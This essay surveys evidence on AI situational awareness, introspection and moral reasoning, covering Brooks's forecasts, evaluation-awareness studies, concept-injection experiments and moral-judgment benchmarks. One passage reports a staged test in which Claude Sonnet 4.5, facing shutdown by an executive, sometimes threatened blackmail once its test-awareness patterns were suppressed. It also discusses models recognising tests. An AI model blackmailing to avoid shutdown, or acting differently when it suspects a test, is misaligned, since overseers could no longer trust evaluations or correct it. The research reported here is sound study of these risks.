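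The forecasts deserve credit when other people expected the event sooner. Brooks said in 2018 that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US sales before 2027, and he remembers that some people took offence at his pessimism. The share in 2025 was under 8.5 per cent, so he was right to be more pessimistic than they were, though even his date now looks much too early. His few forecasts with a latest date are more revealing because they are wrong if the event comes late. He had expected more than one tourist flight a week to the edge of space by 2026, and now concedes that this won't happen. He also says that his forecast of a city banning human drivers from a large area by 2031 is in grave danger of being wrong.

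Brooks grades his own forecasts, which has some advantages. He knows what he meant, he keeps the original wording and dates public, and he explains each verdict so that readers can dispute it. He sometimes grades in ways that hurt his own score. For example, his taxi forecast was about cars that drive themselves, but he now counts services like Waymo's, in which people can intervene remotely. This makes it easier for the event to happen earlier than he predicted and prove him wrong.

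Brooks also decides what counts as a near miss. For the past 18 months or so, he has noted cases where something resembles a predicted event but isn't what people had promised, and he wants to claim accuracy for them. That is often reasonable, since an electric helicopter without wheels is a poor example of a flying car. But a forecaster who settles every borderline case himself will probably settle too many in his own favor. Brooks has also scored several predictions before their dates. He already counts the taxi forecast as correct because he doesn't believe Waymo can go from about ten cities in 2026 to fifty in 2027. He is very likely right, but his judgment is itself a forecast until 2028.

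His experience supports some items on the list more than others. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into people's homes, so he has had years of feedback on how stairs and clutter affect them. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, his judgment about household robots deserves a good deal of trust, but nobody has had that kind of feedback about machines that know they exist.

Brooks's forecast about a robot's idea of its own existence is the closest to the specimen claim and will be the hardest to score. A chatbot can already state that it is an AI system, and someone could install it in a robot today. Brooks could reply that the robot has no *real* idea of its existence, and he has not said what would show that it did. His forecast also only partly conflicts with the specimen claim. The claim's "within 10 to 50 years" runs from 2036 to 2076, while Brooks's "not in my lifetime"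 rules out only the years before 2050. If the first such robot appeared in 2060, both forecasts would be right.

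## What current tests show about self-reflection and situational awareness

A forecast that AI will master an ability "within 10 to 50 years" implies that it hasn't done so already. Researchers have tested whether this is true of situational awareness and self-reflection in language models, mostly since 2024. The main difficulty is ruling out simpler explanations for an accurate self-report, such as a good guess based on the wording of the question.

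### Recognising a test

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, more than 13,000 questions that test whether a language model knows what it is and can act on that knowledge. All 16 models they tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell far short of people on some tasks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites two of the results. Several models predicted their own answers to hypothetical prompts fairly well, but none did much better than chance at predicting which of two rules they would follow when both fitted a situation equally well.

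Models of that period could also be wrong about how they worked. In late 2024, Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are (*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, 2025). It usually replied that it had no such setting, and sometimes confused the term with body temperature.

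In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues studied how well language models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models rate how likely each one was to be a test. The score is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher rating than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 83 per cent, and people scored 92 per cent.

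The criterion for situational awareness suggested earlier requires a system to label at least 80 per cent of sessions correctly when half are tests. The two measures are comparable if the ratings for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width. The best possible accuracy is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where A is the score above and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 75 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 84 per cent for people, so the model would have narrowly failed. The criterion is also harder than Needham's task, because it uses tests made to resemble real use, and many of Needham's came from public benchmarks whose exam-style questions give them away.

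A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a way to look for this inside the model, by listing the words that a given internal state makes the model more likely to say later. Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The list included "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did when Anthropic switched off the internal patterns behind these and similar words.

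This is better evidence than a correct label in one respect, because the model's behavior changed when Anthropic removed the knowledge. But switching off the patterns may have removed more than a suspicion of being tested. A person can think an implausible email is fake without supposing that anyone is studying them. And one contrived scenario can't provide an error rate, which would also require counting how often the same words appear when a model handles genuine email.

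### An expired forecast

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought it more than 50 per cent likely that neural networks, which include language models, would have human-level situational awareness by the end of 2025. That deadline has now passed. He briefly described this awareness as understanding that they are neural networks and how their actions interface with the world. The forecast was one item on a list. He expected most of the items within about two years, but allowed nine more months because other people would judge them by different standards.

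Whether the forecast came true depends on which of those standards is used. By the end of 2025, ordinary chatbots could correctly say that they were neural networks and describe what they could and couldn't do. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, also behaved differently depending on whether its internal state marked a situation as fictional. The forecast probably came true by Ngo's own short explanation, but it had not by Needham's measure as of mid-2025, because people were still better at recognising tests. A later model could have caught up before December.

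However, Needham's comparison is an odd measure of "human-level". It measures how well people recognise tests designed for AI systems, and few people have any reason to be good at that. A closer equivalent would be to put people in a psychology experiment without telling them and count how many notice.

Ngo's confidence is also hard to score because "more than 50 per cent" could mean 51 or 99. His Brier score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25 if the forecast came true, and from 0.25 to 1 if it didn't.

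### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan propose a deliberately undemanding definition of introspection. A model's self-report counts if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They apply this definition to two examples.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. The output described a process of brainstorming, imagery and revision that included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. They did not count this as introspection, because the most likely explanation is that the model was imitating the many accounts of writing in its training text.

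In the other example, Comșa and Shanahan told Gemini Pro 1.0 that it had a sampling temperature setting and asked whether it was high or low. When the temperature was low, the model correctly answered that it was relatively low, citing the consistency of its recent answers. When the temperature was high, the model answered that it had no such setting. They accept a correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection because the model infers the temperature from words that the temperature affected.

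One objection is that anyone else could read the same words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model's report about itself should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. In its experiments, models' reports of their own temperature were no more accurate than a random baseline or another model's predictions. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which reviews the dispute, explains that the reports follow the style of the text. A model that has just written a "factual" sentence tends to report a low temperature, whatever the real setting.

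Forecasters who accept all these results could still give very different dates for introspection, depending on how they define it. A minimal form existed in 2024 by Comșa and Shanahan's definition. Under the stricter definition, which the criteria above use, a model's correct guess about its temperature is evidence of introspection only if the model guesses better than an outside observer.

### Predicting one's own answers

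*Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, made that comparison. They gave each model extra training, known as fine-tuning, in predicting its own behavior. They then asked it about hypothetical cases, such as what the second character of its answer to a certain prompt would be. They trained other models on the same facts about the first model's behavior. The first model predicted its own answers better than the others did, and Binder and colleagues concluded that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

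The result could also come from similarity. Identical twins may predict each other's choices better than strangers can, even though neither can see the other's thoughts. A model could predict itself well for the same reason, because it is more like itself than like any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that accounts for this similarity, using 21 open models, whose internal settings anyone can download, including some that were near-copies of each other.

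The test needed a way to find out what a model "knows" without asking it. Song and colleagues used 1,048 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differed as little as possible. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so its direct preference between sentences S₁ and S₂ is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

If a model finds the first sentence four times as probable as the second, the difference in their log probabilities (natural log) is about 1.4. Song and colleagues then asked each model in words which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it favored one answer over the other. If a model can introspect, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-copy, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

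They found no such advantage. They focused on the 294 pairs that divided the models enough to be informative, and there a model's stated preferences predicted its own probabilities no better than those of closely related models. The models could handle the questions, since they usually chose the grammatical sentence. But their stated and direct preferences agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also found no sign of introspection.

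This weakens the case for introspection but doesn't refute Binder and colleagues. Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction, and a model might have access to its choices in one area but not to its knowledge of grammar. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses a newer benchmark built to separate self-knowledge from what an outsider could infer. It finds that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in particular ways, without being trained for it. If other researchers confirm the finding, the need for special training will no longer be a good objection.

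Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could also pass Binder's test by computing its answer internally and reading off the second character. It would then be using information an outsider lacks, without representing anything about its own thinking. Lindsey similarly thinks that models probably have special access to what they have learned, but that these experiments don't show any explicit awareness of how models process it.

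### Planting a concept in a model

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested self-reflection more directly by changing a model's internal state and checking whether the model's report of that state changed to match.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. To find the activations for "bread", Lindsey asked the model to tell him about bread, recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted their average for other words. He did the same for 50 words chosen at random.

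He then told the model that he might inject a thought into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. While the model read the question and answered, he added the activations for one of the words to its own. In control trials he added nothing. A second model judged the answers. To succeed, a model had to say coherently that it detected a thought, name the right concept, and report the thought before mentioning the word. Otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own answer and inferred the injected thought from that.

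Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials and raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, though with that many controls the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is for the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so a typical setting would give a lower figure. In one failure, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. When he made the injections too strong, the model wrote about the concept as if it were real, or produced gibberish.

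Lindsey checked whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes. They had no such effect on unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had injected the activations for "bread" before the word appeared, the model was more likely to claim that it had intended the word, and it invented a reason. Injecting them afterwards didn't have this effect. The model's answer apparently drew on its earlier internal state, which is evidence of introspection,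 but the invented reason shows that such a report can still be partly made up.

Lindsey's standard for introspective awareness also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in a certain state before it describes that state. He acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence of such a representation.

### Replications in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on Claude, because they can't access its activations. Several groups have used open models instead and agree that the basic effect is real. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, gives results for different versions of Google's Gemma3-27B.

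| Version of Gemma3-27B | Reports a thought when there is one | Reports a thought when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| After basic training on text only | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Finished model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Finished model without its tendency to refuse | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The model with only basic training answers yes about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there is an injection, so it does not detect injections, but the finished model does. Macar and colleagues traced when this changes in OLMo, a model whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. Detection first appears when developers train the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The same later training seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern behind refusals, Gemma detected nearly six times as many injections.

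*Latent Introspection* (2026) found similar underreporting in another open model, Qwen-32B. The model usually denied an earlier injection, even though the probabilities it gave to possible answers showed that the injection had registered. A low score may therefore reflect what a model has learned to say more than what it can detect, and a small change in training could raise the score sharply.

The false alarms in the last row make positive reports much less reliable when injections are rare. A positive report from that version of Gemma is correct about 90 per cent of the time if half of all trials contain an injection, but only about 8 per cent of the time if one trial in a hundred does. Anyone relying on such reports outside the laboratory would probably be closer to the second case.

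Detecting an injection is also easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models often detected that something was wrong but couldn't identify the concept, and guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". In Macar's experiment, the finished Gemma model both detected the injection and named the concept in only 4.6 per cent of trials. In Lindsey's earlier test of Opus 4.1, the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials when he injected random numbers strongly enough, although there was no concept to identify.

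Singh and colleagues tested whether models detected changes to their internal state or only noticed that something was unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's result, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported injected thoughts in these trials. Singh and colleagues then asked the models to identify whether there had been an injection, a manipulated prompt or no interference. Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no interference".

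A very simple program could produce the same pattern. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. It would detect many injections, but nobody would say it was examining itself. They also note that if success in Lindsey's original task proved introspection, Llama-3.1-70B would be much better at introspection than the Claude model he tested.

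Their argument also has limits. A person who feels strange but can't tell whether a drug or bad news is the cause still has some access to their own state. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, and they don't claim that models lack introspection. They also couldn't run the extra trials on Claude. But their results do show that the original design can't distinguish introspection from a general response to anything odd.

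Singh and colleagues also found a simpler flaw in an older kind of test, in which a model is given examples labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. Some of the examples described good or bad behavior, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her. A model could label these correctly by judging the behavior, without any access to its activations. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels so that they no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common answer.

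### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the research behind the "fake" and "fictional" readings in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They use the name "J-space" for the internal patterns their method finds. Each pattern corresponds to a word the model is ready to say if the occasion arises.

In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the pattern for "soccer" ranked near the top of a list of patterns in its internal state. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby. Its report therefore depended on the pattern they replaced.

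The J-space accounts for only about 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in a model's representation of a concept. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the representation mattered. They swapped the J-space part and the rest separately, rescaling both to the same strength, and counted how often the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. This happened in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the J-space part and 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. When they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space, the 5 per cent fell to zero.

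A model therefore seems unable to report most of its processing. In an example from Anthropic, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, still wrote fluent Spanish. The knowledge that controlled its writing was separate from the knowledge it could report.

People's self-knowledge is similarly limited, since they speak grammatically without being able to explain how. A forecast of machine self-reflection could therefore come true only for the contents of the J-space. The criteria should specify which internal states a system has to report, or a model could pass by naming the sport it was thinking of.

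The link between the J-space and what a model says is partly built into the method, which searches for patterns that lead to words. Singh's objection also applies, since using a state to answer a question is different from representing it as one's own. Some readings do look like thoughts about thinking. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, the readings included "thinking" and "imagery" as well as "orange". But the instruction to concentrate could itself have produced those words.

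None of this shows that Claude has experiences, as Anthropic acknowledges. When its researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude's descriptions of what it is like to be Claude became flatter and more mechanical, and so did its descriptions of other people's experiences in imagined scenes. Claude may therefore be using a general ability to write about experience when it describes itself.

### Which criteria current systems meet

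The table compares these results with the criteria for the two abilities.

| Criterion | Evidence as of October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Self-reflection, weak: more confident in right answers than in wrong ones | Met |
| Self-reflection, middling: judges its answers better than the median adult, and predicts itself 10 points better than three outsiders | Partly met. Models have beaten outsiders at self-prediction, but the full test is untried |
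| Self-reflection, strong: aware of its own thoughts as a person is | No agreed test |
| Situational awareness: labels 80 per cent of sessions correctly | Probably just missed in mid-2025, on an easier task |
| Situational awareness: acts on what it knows about its circumstances | Partly met, in a staged scenario |

A forecast of "10 to 50 years" for situational awareness is hard to defend because some of the ability already exists, and over a year ago the estimated shortfall on the labelling test was about five percentage points. A forecaster who expects it no sooner than 2036 needs to explain why closing the remaining gap would take so long. One possible reason is that developers keep making their tests more realistic. If a safety test looked exactly like real use, nobody could recognise it, so a system could fail the criterion indefinitely without being any less aware of its circumstances.

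Ines's forecast for self-reflection depends on how closely the three outsiders in her middling test may resemble the system, which she did not specify. If the organisers choose models from rival companies, her 10 per cent for 2031 looks low, because Binder and colleagues found an advantage of this kind in 2024 and developers can train for it. If they choose near-copies of the system, the results from Song and colleagues suggest that the advantage could vanish, and even 10 per cent might be too high. Ines needs to name the outsiders, or at least say how different they must be, before she revises her curve.

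The experiments are much less useful for predicting when systems will have introspection in Lindsey's fuller sense, where a system represents its own states as well as using them. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in his tests, but success didn't clearly rise with capability among the other models, so there is no clear trend to extrapolate. Detection can also improve suddenly, as it did when Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's tendency to refuse, so it is risky to forecast confidently that this kind of introspection is decades away. But if the detections turn out to come from a simple mechanism that flags unusual activations, even a perfect score would not mean that this kind of introspection was any closer.

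## What current tests show about ethical reasoning

Researchers can check a model's report about itself against its internal state or later behavior, but they have nothing similar to check a moral judgment against. Most studies therefore measure a substitute, such as whether people like the model's answers or would give the same verdict, whether its verdicts stay the same when the wording changes, or how good its reasons are. Current models do very well on some of these measures and rather badly on others.

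### Advice that people prefer

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Turing test to moral questions. The researchers asked 68 introductory philosophy students to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best answers. Five of the acts were serious wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke only social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the study used its first replies. A representative sample of 286 American adults (the abstract says 299) then compared the human and GPT-4 answers to each question, without knowing that a machine had written any of them.

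Each person's ten choices add up to a score from −10 (always preferred GPT-4's answer) to +10 (always preferred the student's). The average score was −2.1 when people chose the answer they agreed with more, and −3.0 when they chose the one that seemed more intelligent. If nobody had chosen "no preference", these averages would mean that people preferred GPT-4's answer in about 6 and 6.5 of the ten choices, respectively. People also rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, fair, trustworthy and rational, but not as more compassionate.

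Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but 80 per cent of participants were right more than half the time. Depending on the question, between 58 and 82 per cent identified the computer's answer. Only seven people had suspected a machine before being told. Many said that word choice and length gave it away, and GPT-4's answers were longer, averaging 405 characters against 324 for the human answers. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes GPT-4's high ratings to style. The comparison also required little moral skill, because nearly everyone agrees that acts such as armed robbery are wrong and the human answers came from beginners.

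Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a much stronger competitor, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas. People rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In a separate comparison, GPT's explanations also rated slightly higher than ordinary people's. Scientific American quotes the preprint's conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

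That conclusion goes further than the ratings support. People were saying which advice they liked, and an adviser can earn high ratings by writing smoothly or by telling them what they already believe. Appiah also writes for a newspaper, and his column has to interest thousands of readers who don't have the problem. Still, the study is good evidence that machines can give moral advice that people find as good as an expert's.

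### Delphi and the majority view

A machine can also learn people's verdicts directly. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million of crowdworkers' judgments of everyday situations, taken from existing datasets. They wanted it to predict what people would say, not to establish what is right. On new examples, Delphi matched the crowdworkers 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reported 79.5 per cent for the later GPT-4.

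Delphi could take account of context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations with added details. Delphi's judgments shifted in the same direction as people's in all of them, but matched the size of the shift in only 74.5 per cent.

The public sent Delphi more than four million questions and found many strange answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes asking it about spending different amounts on Christmas presents for one's children. Delphi rated $15 as reasonable and both $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and gave a negative answer only at $15 billion. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi made mistakes people rarely make, on questions such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". They also tested it on about 8,000 statements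 that a particular group of people has a particular human right. Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them overall, but about 6 per cent of those about groups such as the poor and the homeless. It also rated eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Most of the crowdworkers were educated white Americans.

These failures suggest that Delphi had learned many verdicts without reliably learning the principles behind them. Jiang and colleagues later added ten explicit moral rules and a procedure for finding the verdict that contradicts the fewest other judgments. These additions bring the system closer to what Moor called an explicit ethical agent.

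High agreement can mislead even without such failures. If 70 per cent of people think an act is wrong and 30 per cent think it is fine, two people chosen at random agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A machine that always gives the majority view agrees with a random person 70 per cent of the time. By this measure the machine is better at ethics than people, although it has learned only which opinion is more common.

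### One dilemma with the details changed

Testers can learn more from altered cases, the test of ethical reasoning suggested earlier. In one hypothetical case, Mr Hall, who is 70, has gangrene in one foot. His surgeon expects him to die within weeks unless she amputates. He is clear-headed, understands this and refuses. His daughter begs the surgeon to operate anyway. Should the surgeon amputate?

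A competent reasoner would probably say no, because an adult who understands the consequences may refuse treatment, even if he will die without it. It might add that the surgeon should find out what he is afraid of, since he may wrongly believe he would have to leave his home. The tester then makes one change at a time.

| Change to the case | What a competent reasoner should do |
|---|---|
| Mr Hall becomes Mr Okafor | Give the same verdict for the same reasons |
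| The options are labelled (A) and (B) instead of Case 1 and Case 2 | Give the same verdict for the same reasons |
| The question becomes "Should she respect his refusal?" | Answer "yes" instead of "no", which is the same advice |
| He is delirious, and agreed to the operation yesterday while lucid | Reverse the verdict, because his considered wish was to have it |
| He insists that the foot isn't his | Ask for an assessment of whether he understands his situation |
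| He is 15 | Discuss his age and the law, and perhaps change the verdict |

The first three changes are morally irrelevant and the last three are relevant. In the last case, reasonable people disagree about how far a 15-year-old may refuse life-saving treatment. A tester therefore shouldn't penalise either verdict, but could fairly penalise an answer that ignored his age.

A simple score uses only the irrelevant changes and those that clearly ought to reverse the verdict:

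$$D = P(\text{verdict changes} \mid \text{relevant change}) - P(\text{verdict changes} \mid \text{irrelevant change})$$

A system that changes its verdict after 85 per cent of the relevant changes and 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones scores 0.75 (0.85 minus 0.10). A system that always answers "no" is perfectly consistent but scores 0, as does one that tosses a coin. The tester should also repeat the original case word for word, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

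The method also gives some evidence about whether a stated reason is the real one. If a system says that the surgeon must not operate because Mr Hall is lucid, but gives the same verdict when he is delirious, the verdict probably didn't depend on his lucidity. Researchers rarely check this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that test language models' moral competence and found none that investigated whether a model's stated reasons were the basis of its verdicts.

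### Details that shouldn't matter

Language models have often failed the easier half of this test, which is to keep the same judgment when nothing relevant changes. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and they favored inaction more strongly when breaking a rule would do more good than harm.

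A preference for inaction isn't obviously a mistake, since many philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it. A second study, with 490 people, found a bias that is much harder to defend. Cheung and colleagues report that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so those models' advice depended on the question's wording. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that people showed no such tendency.

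Suppose that, in Mr Hall's case, a model answers "no" 70 per cent of the time when asked whether the surgeon should operate, and 60 per cent of the time when asked whether she should hold off. A consistent adviser says "no" to exactly one of these questions, so the two figures should add up to 100. They add up to 130, so a model that answers both questions must contradict itself by saying "no" to both at least 30 per cent of the time.

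In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up, which applies to both flattering and unflattering findings. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using four dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, the characteristics covered by discrimination law. All nine models showed significant biases, and which groups they favored depended on the model and the dilemma.

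*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* calls consistency an uncontroversial ethical requirement, but accepts that human judgment often falls short of it because intuitions respond to irrelevant details. A forecaster therefore has to say whether a machine must be as consistent as a typical person or as consistent as an adviser should be. The first standard is considerably lower, but the models that leaned towards "no" failed to meet even that one in this respect.

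### Grading the reasons

A system could handle every altered case correctly and still explain its verdicts badly, or give a good explanation of a verdict that other people reject. Most tests can't detect either. In the review by Snoswell and colleagues, 75 per cent of the papers compared models' verdicts with a supposed right answer, while 39 per cent assessed the quality of the models' reasons.

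Nearly all the papers also gave the model a short description in which someone had already picked out what mattered. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. In a real hospital, an adviser might start with forty pages of notes on Mr Hall, including a nurse's one-line note that he seemed confused during the night. Noticing that line may be the hardest part. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information.

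*MoReBench* (2025) is the most thorough attempt so far to grade moral reasoning. It has 1,000 dilemmas in which either a person wants advice or an AI system must act by itself. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy listed at least 20 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid and weighted them by importance, and a second expert reviewed the list. The 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria in all.

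The benchmark doesn't depend on agreed verdicts. To check this, one group of experts wrote careful answers to 30 of the dilemmas, and another group wrote equally careful answers arguing for the opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference easily explained by chance, while deliberately weaker answers scored significantly lower. Experts can therefore agree fairly well on what good reasoning includes even when they disagree about the conclusion.

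The table shows how 14 models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, did on the 500 dilemmas used for testing.

| What the criteria assess | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Identifying what is morally relevant | 52.7% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% |
| Helping someone decide what to do | 50.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |

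The models were much better at avoiding bad advice than at explaining how to weigh one consideration against another. In Mr Hall's case, a model might mention both his freedom to refuse and the value of his life without explaining why one should outweigh the other.

The experts' careful answers, at around 500 words, also scored far below the maximum of 1, so these figures don't mean that the models were half as good as experts. Longer reasoning is more likely to meet a given criterion, which may be why smaller models, whose visible reasoning tends to be longer, often beat larger ones from the same company. For some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, *MoReBench* could grade only a summary of the reasoning. Another language model graded the reasoning, and its marks matched human graders' marks only imperfectly.

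*MoReBench* also found almost no correlation between these scores and the same models' results in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. If that is right, a forecaster can't assume that moral reasoning improves whenever those skills do. But with only 14 models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.65, and a relationship is hard to see among models that are all fairly strong.

Evidence on newer models is scarce. There seem to be no published *MoReBench* scores for the leading systems of 2026, and *A moral Turing test*, which appeared that year, uses answers from two versions of GPT-3.5. METR found that recent models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but judging someone else's argument is only part of ethical reasoning.

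Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues at several universities have proposed a stricter standard. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, distinguishes moral performance, which means giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them on the basis of what is morally relevant. A model that has learned to answer "no" whenever a patient refuses treatment performs well on Mr Hall's original case. A competent model answers "no" because Mr Hall understands what he is refusing, so its answer changes when he becomes delirious. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, the paper argues that competence is probably the best evidence that a system will keep behaving well at scale. That seems right, because nobody can test every case in advance. The roadmap explains how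 to build tests of competence but doesn't settle whether any current model would pass them.

### When the experts disagree

Snoswell and colleagues warn that the majority judgments of a group of ethicists can be inconsistent even if each member's judgments are consistent. Suppose three ethicists consider Mr Hall's case. Each thinks that the surgeon should respect his refusal only if he understands his situation and an informed refusal outweighs the chance to save a life.

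| | Does he understand? | Does an informed refusal outweigh saving a life? | Should she respect his refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ethicist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second ethicist | Yes | No | No |
| Third ethicist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A machine that matched the majority on every question would accept both reasons for respecting the refusal but still advise the surgeon to operate. A consistent machine would have to disagree with the majority on at least one question, so agreement with people and consistency can conflict. A single score that combined the two would hide this conflict.

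Relying on one expert avoids the contradiction, but the system then learns only that expert's views. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient's refusal of treatment. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could predict its trainer's verdicts.

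Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a machine is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it gives adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. This is close to how people judge one another, and a forecaster could turn most of it into a test. But someone has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. A panel of respected thinkers in 1750 might well have accepted slavery and marked down a machine that correctly rejected it.

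### Feeling and responsibility

Some people would reject all these tests because they believe that moral judgment requires feeling. They think a machine that has never cared about anyone can describe cruelty but can't really judge it to be wrong. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that people often believe moral agency requires the capacity to think and feel, and may therefore be unwilling to trust machines with moral decisions. Others have proposed chatbots as advisers precisely because they have no emotions to distort their judgment.

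A related objection is that a moral judge must be answerable for the result. If the surgeon wrongly lets Mr Hall die, she can feel guilt, lose her licence or apologise to his daughter. A language model can produce an apology, but it loses nothing if its judgement is wrong.

The best reply to both objections is that advice can be good whoever gives it. If the surgeon received an anonymous letter about the case, she could check whether it had the facts right, mentioned the patient's confusion in the night and gave reasons she could defend to his family. She wouldn't need to know whether the writer had wept over it, and she would still be responsible for the decision. Snoswell and colleagues similarly set aside whether models have moral status and place any guilt or blame on the user or developer.

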